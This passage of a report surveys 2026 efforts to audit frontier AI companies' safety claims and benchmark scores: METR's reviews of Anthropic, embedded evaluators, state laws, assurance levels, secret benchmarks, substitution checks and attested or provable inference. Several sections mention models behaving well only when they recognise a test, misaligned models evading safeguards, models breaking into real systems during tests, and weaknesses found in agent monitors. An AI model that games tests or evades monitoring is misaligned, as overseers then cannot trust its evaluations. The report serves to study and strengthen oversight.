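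The history of benchmark checking fits this argument. Epoch AI could check GPQA Diamond scores with ordinary access but could not rerun the o3 preview. A model in internal use may have no published score to check. There are exceptions when an outsider runs the test. For example, the UK institute recreated and studied what Claude Mythos 5 had done in the institute's hacking exercise.

People who share Holz's view of the problem propose different remedies. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that publishing more can't be enough, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and that auditors should examine them in private. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, would rather the evidence were public, because the science of these risks is too young for anyone to rely on an auditor's private judgement. Cotra also doubts that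 auditors have much to verify yet, because companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that a test could clearly confirm or refute, and giving auditors deeper access would not make vague claims checkable.

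## 2026: audits of companies' safety claims and the rules that call for them

An auditor can check a benchmark score by rerunning the benchmark and comparing the results. A company's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe draws partly on internal records, so the auditor has to read those records instead and judge whether they support the conclusion. METR did this for Anthropic several times in 2026.

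### Judging an argument instead of a score

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. These include claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers most likely.

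Another claim is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Four narrower claims support this one, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Two of the four are that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion is stronger than any of the claims supporting it.

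That reasoning can be sound if the four kinds of evidence are independent, because each then removes some of the remaining doubt, but it is weaker if they share a flaw. For example, if models behave well mainly when they recognise a test, both the old and the new test results will make them look safer than they are. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument.

The claims about safeguards are also hard to check, because a badly misaligned model might try to evade the safeguards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned. If the safeguards would stop 80% of the resulting catastrophes, the risk is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. If they would stop only 40% because the model tries to evade them, the risk is 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. Benchmark scores can't settle whether 80% or 40% is more realistic, so an auditor has to decide from records of how the monitoring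 has performed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models automating AI research, and judged that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make.

METR published three more documents in October and November:

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | Main conclusion |
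|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report on misalignment (20 October) | the internal version of the report | could veto or redact, but redacted nothing | risk probably low, evidence weak |
| Review of the August report on automated research (5 November) | the private version and extensive internal data | could redact non-public information | risk low in July, but Anthropic may already have crossed its early warning threshold |
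| Assessment of the speed of progress (5 November) | internal data and about 15 interviews | redacted most of the most informative evidence | progress about twice as fast as before |

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about later, more capable models.

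The internal report also contained examples, left out of the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the reviewers had seen nothing beyond the internal report, and they described their work as "relatively lightweight". METR made minor changes to the text after feedback from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions.

### Has progress doubled in speed?

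The November assessment went much further. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself.

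METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 / points gained per month before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in nearly two.

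The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

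A low starting rate makes an acceleration look larger. For example, if Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 was a third higher than measured, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.4. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

The headline figure of "about twice" was therefore a judgement based on the index and other internal evidence, and most but not all of the team shared it. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

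In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait for it to run, and the experiment may produce nothing useful. The interviews and data therefore gave METR a much more cautious picture than it would have got by asking employees how productive they felt.

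METR also compared the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". None of these methods is nearly precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording defensibly described the central estimate, but it hid how close Anthropic was to a figure with consequences for its safety policy.

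METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by July. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this decision more on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models than on what it had observed from current ones.

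### What Anthropic withheld and what readers can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

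Bot Mutiny lists the missing material, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the redaction mattered to a finding. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which they don't for most internal tests.

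Readers can examine METR's benchmark estimates, see how much the result changes under different assumptions, and compare the trend for released models with Epoch AI's public index. But they can't repeat the parts of the analysis that use unreleased models' internal records, or judge whether METR was right to give that evidence so much weight. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

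In a post described by Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research. The concern about rivals is serious, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk that the audit examined. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument, and readers can't tell which motive is behind it.

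Other limits came from how the two organisations worked together. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts access and free tokens from the companies it assesses.

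### Putting auditors inside the company

On 12 September, after the August report but before METR's reviews of it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow the improvement of AI models. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

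Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. The team has six people, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. They have company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analyses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to have technical expertise and no shares in the company they evaluate.

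Even preparing records for an outsider can uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed some transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts while collecting material to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

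Critics doubt that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician and auditor, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk would soon go to staff drinks and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges thinks METR was already too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

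METR's later reviews are evidence against the claim that it could not criticise Anthropic. In them, METR found the evidence on misalignment inadequate, questioned the wording of a public report and drew attention to the redactions. But METR began this work before Anthropic introduced the embedded arrangement, so the reviews can't show how months of working side by side would affect its judgement. They also don't answer Gyges's objection that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it, a power that banks don't have over their government supervisors.

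Redaction was another point of disagreement. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove information that was sensitive for security, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo replied that a company that reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected decisions about redaction to be more political and commercial than technical. In November, Anthropic let METR publish unfavourable conclusions, as Amodei had promised, but withheld the evidence that others would have needed to test them. The proposal left room for this because it protected findings but not the evidence behind them.

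Chiodo also questioned whether auditors would have enough people and the right kind of access. In Chiodo's view, a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need to talk to staff. METR's 15 or so interviews partly met that need. Chiodo also thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, because a team can't audit roles it lacks. By that standard, two and a half full-time people, or six, can cover only a small part of what a large AI company does. They could still answer a narrow question well, and the November assessment was mostly limited to one.

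### Hidden choices in the auditor's own work

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, published in September 2026, raises the question of how to make the results of auditors' access useful. An auditor who can see everything still has to draw a finding from the material, and can make mistakes in doing so that nobody else will see.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded mistakes of this kind in their own work. They were checking whether five safety benchmarks measure what they claim to measure, using two open models with 7 billion parameters. For each of 200 questions per benchmark, they made edits that should matter, such as reversing the point being tested, and edits that should not, such as changing the format or rewording. They then compared the effects:

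ratio = average effect of edits that should matter / largest average effect of the harmless edits

The denominator has a minimum value of 0.01 to avoid division by zero. A failed audit can therefore produce a high ratio, which makes the benchmark appear to respond to the right thing. Suppose that the important edits move the score by 0.10 and the harmless ones by 0.08, which gives a ratio of 1.25. If a software fault hides the effect of the harmless edits, the denominator falls to 0.01 and the ratio rises to 10.

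Faults like this occurred more than once. In one case, the program changed the labels on the answer options, but the scoring code never read the new labels, so every one of these edited prompts for the TruthfulQA and BBQ benchmarks reached the scorer unchanged. An earlier check had missed the problem because it examined different code, where nearly all the edits had worked. Another fault made harmless edits appear to have exactly zero effect, because the program received only the model's most likely tokens, not the ones it needed. The researchers had introduced that fault while repairing another one, and found it only by looking at the raw probabilities.

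Other faults concerned the interpretation of results. In one set of runs, the program could extract an answer from only 44% of one model's replies to TruthfulQA and counted the rest as wrong. On BBQ, which tests for social bias, a low ratio could mean either a bad benchmark or a fair model, because a fair model should not change its answers when the tested attribute changes.

Li and colleagues then set six conditions that a result must meet before anyone relies on it. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed, but none could have, because two of the conditions existed only as proposals. The study also covers only two small models and one type of audit, which differs greatly from METR's. It is good evidence that invisible faults can change an audit's conclusion, but it does not show how often they do.

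The same concern applies to METR's assessment. Its estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the auditor's choices, which readers know only because METR published the alternatives. They can't see how much the auditor's choices mattered for the redacted evidence.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An accurate audit makes no difference if the company ignores it. Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler looked for public evidence that companies respond, in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They collected 449 reports on leading models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings. The team then narrowed them down:

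| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| all findings | 1,120 |
| adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard by developers' own published standards | 211 |
| findings that also met the team's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| significant findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented response | 154 |

Companies had documented an adequate response to only 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%. Governments had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

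The 86% without a documented response is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly credited the outside finding. A company that quietly fixed a fault, perhaps because the details could help attackers, would count as not having responded. Companies also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

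Public documentation does not prove that a fix worked, either. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI reported repairing the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the repairs. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, company responses, repairs and follow-up checks.

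### What the rules require

Several laws and commitments now call for disclosure or outside assessment, but they differ in how far they bind companies.

| Rule | Status | Requirement for outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | voluntary for companies to sign, supports compliance with the EU's AI Act | independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | law in force since January 2026 | no annual audit |
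| New York's RAISE Act | law from 1 January 2027 | no annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | law from the start of 2027 | annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | voluntary | outside auditors in place by 31 December 2026 |

Companies that sign the EU code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for serious risks. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be at least as safe, or if the company searched early enough but could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception matters because few organisations have the necessary expertise. The code does not require evaluators to confirm the scores in a launch announcement.

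Li and colleagues point out that the AI Act, NIST's voluntary risk framework and China's national standard GB/T 45654 all ask for documented evidence of how a company evaluated its model, but do not prescribe any particular academic benchmark. A company can meet such a requirement with a thorough record of its own tests.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents. Developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A seriously misleading safety claim could lead to legal action, but the law doesn't require anyone to check the claim beforehand. The ban usually wouldn't apply to an inflated score on a mathematics test, because that is not usually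 a statement about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They too must publish safety frameworks, and they must report any critical safety incident within 72 hours. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. An auditor might examine benchmark results that a company uses to support its safety decisions. But auditing a developer once a year is different from checking each score it publishes, and a company may release several models between audits.

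The White House accord, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. Anthropic describes its pledge as a partnership with independent external "auditors or evaluators", a phrase that covers a wide range of work.

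Companies will thus have to choose their auditors before they know the standards for those controls. Krywko found in September that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit either. Proposals such as AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit can justify, are meant to fill that gap. None of the five rules specifically requires anyone to verify a published benchmark score. If a developer overstates its result on a coding test in 2027, the person most likely to point it out will still be an independent tester who chose to rerun the test.

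## Late 2026: proposals for more reliable audits

The White House accord commits six AI companies to hiring outside auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have also set a January date for board reviews. Neither measure requires anyone to check benchmark scores. Researchers have proposed four ways to make such checks routine and more reliable: have outside bodies run the tests, grade audits by how much confidence they justify, manage the tests better, and use secure hardware or cryptography to prove which model produced a result.

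### Outside bodies run the launch benchmarks

In 2026 a researcher who had helped write OpenAI's post about the flaws in SWE-bench Verified proposed that companies stop running their own launch benchmarks. The scheme has three steps:

1. At least a week before release, the company gives an outside body API access to a version of the model very close to the one it will release, and says which benchmarks it wants.
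2. The outside body runs them with a standard method. If the company prefers its own harness, the outside body runs the tests in both.
3. The outside body publishes all the results at launch, whatever they show.

This would remove most of the differences in settings between companies, and between one company's successive models. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that reporting scores from two harnesses is practical but expensive. One run in each at maximum effort cost about $43,000 in total.

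Selective reporting would be harder but still possible. A company could run many benchmarks privately and then request only those on which its model did well. A fixed list of tests for every company would prevent this. The scheme also works only if the company submits the same version of the model that it releases, which the proposal acknowledges is hard to verify. Contaminated or faulty questions would distort the outside body's scores as much as the company's.

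A week would also leave little time to read transcripts. Outside testers with a launch deadline would feel the same pressure that can lead a company's team to report seven attempts instead of ten.

Parts of the scheme already exist. METR and Apollo test some models for safety before release, while Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run ordinary benchmarks, mostly afterward. The proposed stopgap is for companies to agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and sign a joint report covering current and older models. That would make scores easier to compare, but the companies would still be testing their own models.

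### Crash tests and company accounts

One model for the proposal is Euro NCAP, a voluntary program that has published crash-test ratings for new cars in Europe since 1997. Carmakers first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Euro NCAP has since changed its tests repeatedly, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. AI developers often don't do this for scores from different versions of a test.

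The analogy with car crash tests is weaker on the technical side. A crash tester can buy the same car as the public, but an AI company can change a model after the test without any visible sign. Published benchmark questions can also end up in a model's training data and make the test easier, whereas publishing the details of a crash test doesn't make the crash less severe.

Emissions testing is a closer comparison. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected the official test from steering wheel position, speed and other signs. When the software did not detect a test, the emission controls worked less well. Volkswagen's engineers had to program this behaviour, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

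The proposal's other model is financial auditing, in which a company prepares its own accounts under common rules and an auditor checks them. This is closer to checking a score the developer reports than to having someone else run the test. The United States found that common rules and auditors were not enough, and after a series of corporate scandals it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee the auditors.

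Companies currently have little reason to give up control of their launch scores. The proposal's author hopes that once one company submits to outside testing, its rivals' refusal will look suspicious. Recent experience is mixed. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies would not let the UK AI Security Institute test new models, which was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The institute did test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, so the refusals evidently did not cover every model. Also in September, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Both accept outside testing but want to choose who does it. Large customers and governments could change this by making outside tests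 a condition of their contracts.

Under the proposal, the testing bodies would be non-profits funded by companies, governments and donors. No single funder would be essential, and the companies would have no seats on the boards. This would protect a testing body if one company threatened to withdraw its funding, but less well if the whole industry did. If five companies each paid 15% of the budget, the body could survive losing any one of them, but together they would supply three-quarters of its money.

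### Four levels of assurance

A standard benchmark run can't establish whether a company follows its safety policy or has left out unfavourable results. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI published with many co-authors in January 2026, covers these wider claims. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

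| Level | Time and access | Main evidence | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months, black-box access to several versions | auditors' own tests, company statements, a few interviews | dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in safeguards | abilities that take skill to draw out, anything the company hides |
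| AAL-2, moderate | months, grey-box access, internal documents | repeats of some internal tests, samples of logs, interviews across departments | carelessness, selective use of favourable results | problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | several years, white-box access to all models | continuous monitoring, full records of computing use, authority to examine anything | most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
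| AAL-4, very high | continuous, several independent teams | hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor at AAL-1 might report that it had tested a model for three weeks and found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had reproduced the company's tests and that the company had followed its own rules for releasing the model. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even a government that expects the other side to cheat, for example under a treaty between the United States and China.

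Confirming a published score requires the kind of evidence auditors gather at AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors can run their own tests but mostly have to rely on the company's account of how it ran its tests. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. An audit of a single score could include both checks without examining the rest of the company.

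*Frontier AI Auditing* gives very rough cost estimates: $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. At the lowest AAL-2 price, auditing each of the six companies in the White House accord once a year would cost about $6 million in total, and finding enough qualified people would probably be harder than finding the money.

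According to the January paper, AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 was expected to be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. The paper recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

METR's autumn work at Anthropic does not fit into one level. The 11-week assessment of research speed drew on internal data and staff interviews, as in AAL-2, but METR could not try the unreleased models, and the assessment covered one question instead of the company's general practices. The team now working inside Anthropic has some of the continuity of AAL-3 but lacks the authority to examine everything.

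The levels are also meant to prevent the common mistake of treating a sound finding about one system as a finding about the whole company. A company may have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier model in internal use. Even a single product can change when its developer edits the system prompt, adds a tool or sends requests to a different model. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that findings expire when their main assumptions stop being true. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing parts automatically.

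Higher levels require auditors to be more independent. AAL-1 auditors must disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they must also have several sources of revenue and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, funding must come from someone other than the audited company.

Higher levels of the scheme have not yet been shown to lead to more accurate conclusions. A level describes what auditors receive and do, and a team with full access can still make the kind of software error that Li and colleagues found in their own audit. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, so they have an interest in demand for such work.

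### The industry's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outsiders a smaller role. It describes how leading developers use outside assessment "where appropriate" to complement their internal work. Outsiders can confirm a company's results, test its claims independently, or supply expertise it lacks. They would get only the information necessary for the task.

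The forum suggests focusing on confirming results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a threshold. If a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous ability, a small error could change the decision, so repeating that test is a better use of limited time than repeating one with a clear result.

If a company chooses when an assessment is appropriate, it can avoid one when it expects bad results. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that an exact rerun may be impossible if the technique reveals commercially sensitive information. On an agent benchmark, that information could include the harness, which often affects the score more than anything else. The forum's report explicitly excludes general performance tests and wider auditing, so it does not cover launch scores.

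### Secret questions and supervised sessions

Even a good auditor can't get reliable results from a bad test. *BetterBench* (2024), an early attempt to improve test quality, assessed benchmarks against 46 criteria and offered their creators a checklist of minimum standards. But a checklist doesn't stop questions from going out of date, and later proposals put more weight on replacing old questions.

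Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, compare AI testing unfavourably with university entrance exams, which have supervisors and new questions. They built a prototype called PeerBench:

1. A contributor writes a secret test with a scoring program and registers a hash of both. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The contributor runs the test once on every registered model and saves the answers.
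3. At least three reviewers see a small random part of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
4. PeerBench averages each model's results, giving more weight to better tests.
5. When new tests replace old ones, PeerBench publishes the old tests, the answers and the reviews. Anyone can then use the hash to check that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results.

A test's weight depends on its average quality rating *q* and the contributor's reputation score *r*:

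weight = max(0, 0.7*q* + 0.3 × min(2, *r*/100))

The highest possible weight is 2.0. A test with a quality rating of zero still has a weight of 0.6 if its contributor has a reputation of 200 or more, so a respected contributor's poor test can count for 30% as much as an excellent one. Reviewers earn reputation by agreeing with the consensus, which discourages careless reviews but also penalises a reviewer who is the only one to notice a wrong answer.

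Wohnig and colleagues also discuss the problem of comparing models that arrive at different times. If PeerBench tests each model as soon as it arrives, later models face different questions, and a developer may have trained its next model on questions that its previous model received. If PeerBench tests models together in shared sessions with new questions, the comparison is fair within each session, but developers have to wait and contributors have to keep writing questions. The prototype favours immediate testing.

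In the full proposal, every model runs in a sealed environment under the same conditions. The prototype instead sends questions to the developers' own services. Developers can therefore see the questions, as with ARC Prize's "semi-private" games, and the procedure does not prove that the service runs the named model.

### Finding faults without publishing the test

Keeping test questions secret protects them from contamination, but it also means fewer people can notice mistakes. For example, Epoch AI released the corrected FrontierMath 19 months after announcing the benchmark. Making questions public did not guarantee quick repairs either. SWE-bench Verified is public, but OpenAI published its audit more than a year after creating the benchmark.

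Publishing a random sample is a possible compromise. If 10% of the questions are faulty, the chance that a sample of 30 contains at least one faulty question is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

Reviewing the sample would almost certainly show that the test has errors, but it would not find those in the remaining questions or give a precise estimate of the total. If reviewers found errors in three of the 30 questions, the error rate of the whole test could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Someone would still have to check every question to repair the test, probably under a confidentiality agreement.

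AI models now make it much cheaper to check every question in a benchmark. Epoch AI and OpenAI both used them to find faults that people had missed, and Truong and colleagues' statistical method can help identify which questions to check. Benchmark creators could run such checks before release and again whenever scores rise or stall unexpectedly. Human reviewers should also check some of the questions in which the models found no fault, to measure how many faults the models miss. Testers should keep every model's answers so that they can rescore them after the benchmark is corrected.

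Each correction to a benchmark should produce a new version number. Otherwise, readers could mistake a jump in score like GPT-5.5's on FrontierMath Tier 4 for progress by the model. It would also help to set in advance a rule for when a benchmark expires. It might expire when chance can explain the gaps between the leading models, or when models score clearly lower on new questions than on old ones. These rules would leave the harness, the budget and the identity of the model unchecked.

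### Is this the model it claims to be?

An outsider who sends a question to a commercial service receives only text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how the provider could use a smaller model, a compressed or fine-tuned version, or a different company's model under the advertised name. Any substitution, even an unintended one, can invalidate a test.

*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a statistical check for substituted models that needs only the replies. The auditor calculates how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest providers use different temperatures and system prompts, which make the whole batch more or less surprising, but another model's replies tend to stay unusual at every temperature. One audit takes 200 requests and two to eight minutes on a graphics processor (GPU), and costs less than $0.16 in fees. The experiments covered 26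 honest services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, and six substitute models.

An audit needs more requests when a provider substitutes only some replies. If the provider substitutes 10% of them, an audit of 10 requests has a 35% chance of receiving no substitutes, while an audit of 200 would receive about 20.

The method requires the claimed model's probabilities, so an outsider can use it only when the weights are public. Closed models are harder to identify. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to do so from the reasoning summaries that some services display, because checks based on style or ordinary output are often easy to defeat. Ideally, a developer reporting a launch score would supply stronger evidence of the model's identity than a statistical resemblance.

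### Tests inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware can sign a statement of what software it loaded, called an attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to connect a score to a particular model and test:

1. The protected environment starts from publicly known software, creates an encryption key and attests to both.
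2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and test code.
3. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that combines the result with hashes of the model, code and questions.
4. A public log records the statement. Customers can later check that a service running in secure hardware uses a model with the same hash.

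Neither side sees the other's secrets, and the developer can't quietly change the model or the settings. The team tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, the compressed model scored 51.4%, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary GPU. An audit of a compressed model may therefore misstate the full model's score.

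The prototype was also slow, producing 1.8 tokens per second compared with 202 on the GPU. The paper's introduction says the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but the detailed results give $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the prototype and $0.12 for the GPU, which is 48 times as much. The 21.7 figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without the protection. Most of the expense came from using a processor poorly suited to language models.

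Newer GPUs with built-in protection have nearly eliminated this slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured it at about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight with MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters. Poor configurations slowed the model by 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection holds. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a clear delay with two smaller models on an older chip. Attestation is quick, taking about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026).

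Now that overheads are low, a bigger problem is that the developer may own the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers kept overheads low partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. An auditor could reduce this risk by using a neutral data centre, but would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Repeating the test on several makers' hardware would make a false result less likely, but would also give attackers more places to steal the model or the questions.

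### Proofs that need no trusted machine

A cryptographic proof can show, without secure hardware, that a particular model produced a reply. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, which fixes the weights without necessarily revealing them. With each reply, the developer supplies a proof that those weights produced it, and anyone can check the proof without rerunning the model.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced such a system, FlashProve, in November. The company tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. A published commitment could have quickly settled the 2025 dispute over that model by showing that the version on Chatbot Arena was not the one people could download. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at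 70 to 95 times.

FlashProve's proofs have a narrow scope. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system, FlashProve handles passages of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one token per proof. It doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes.

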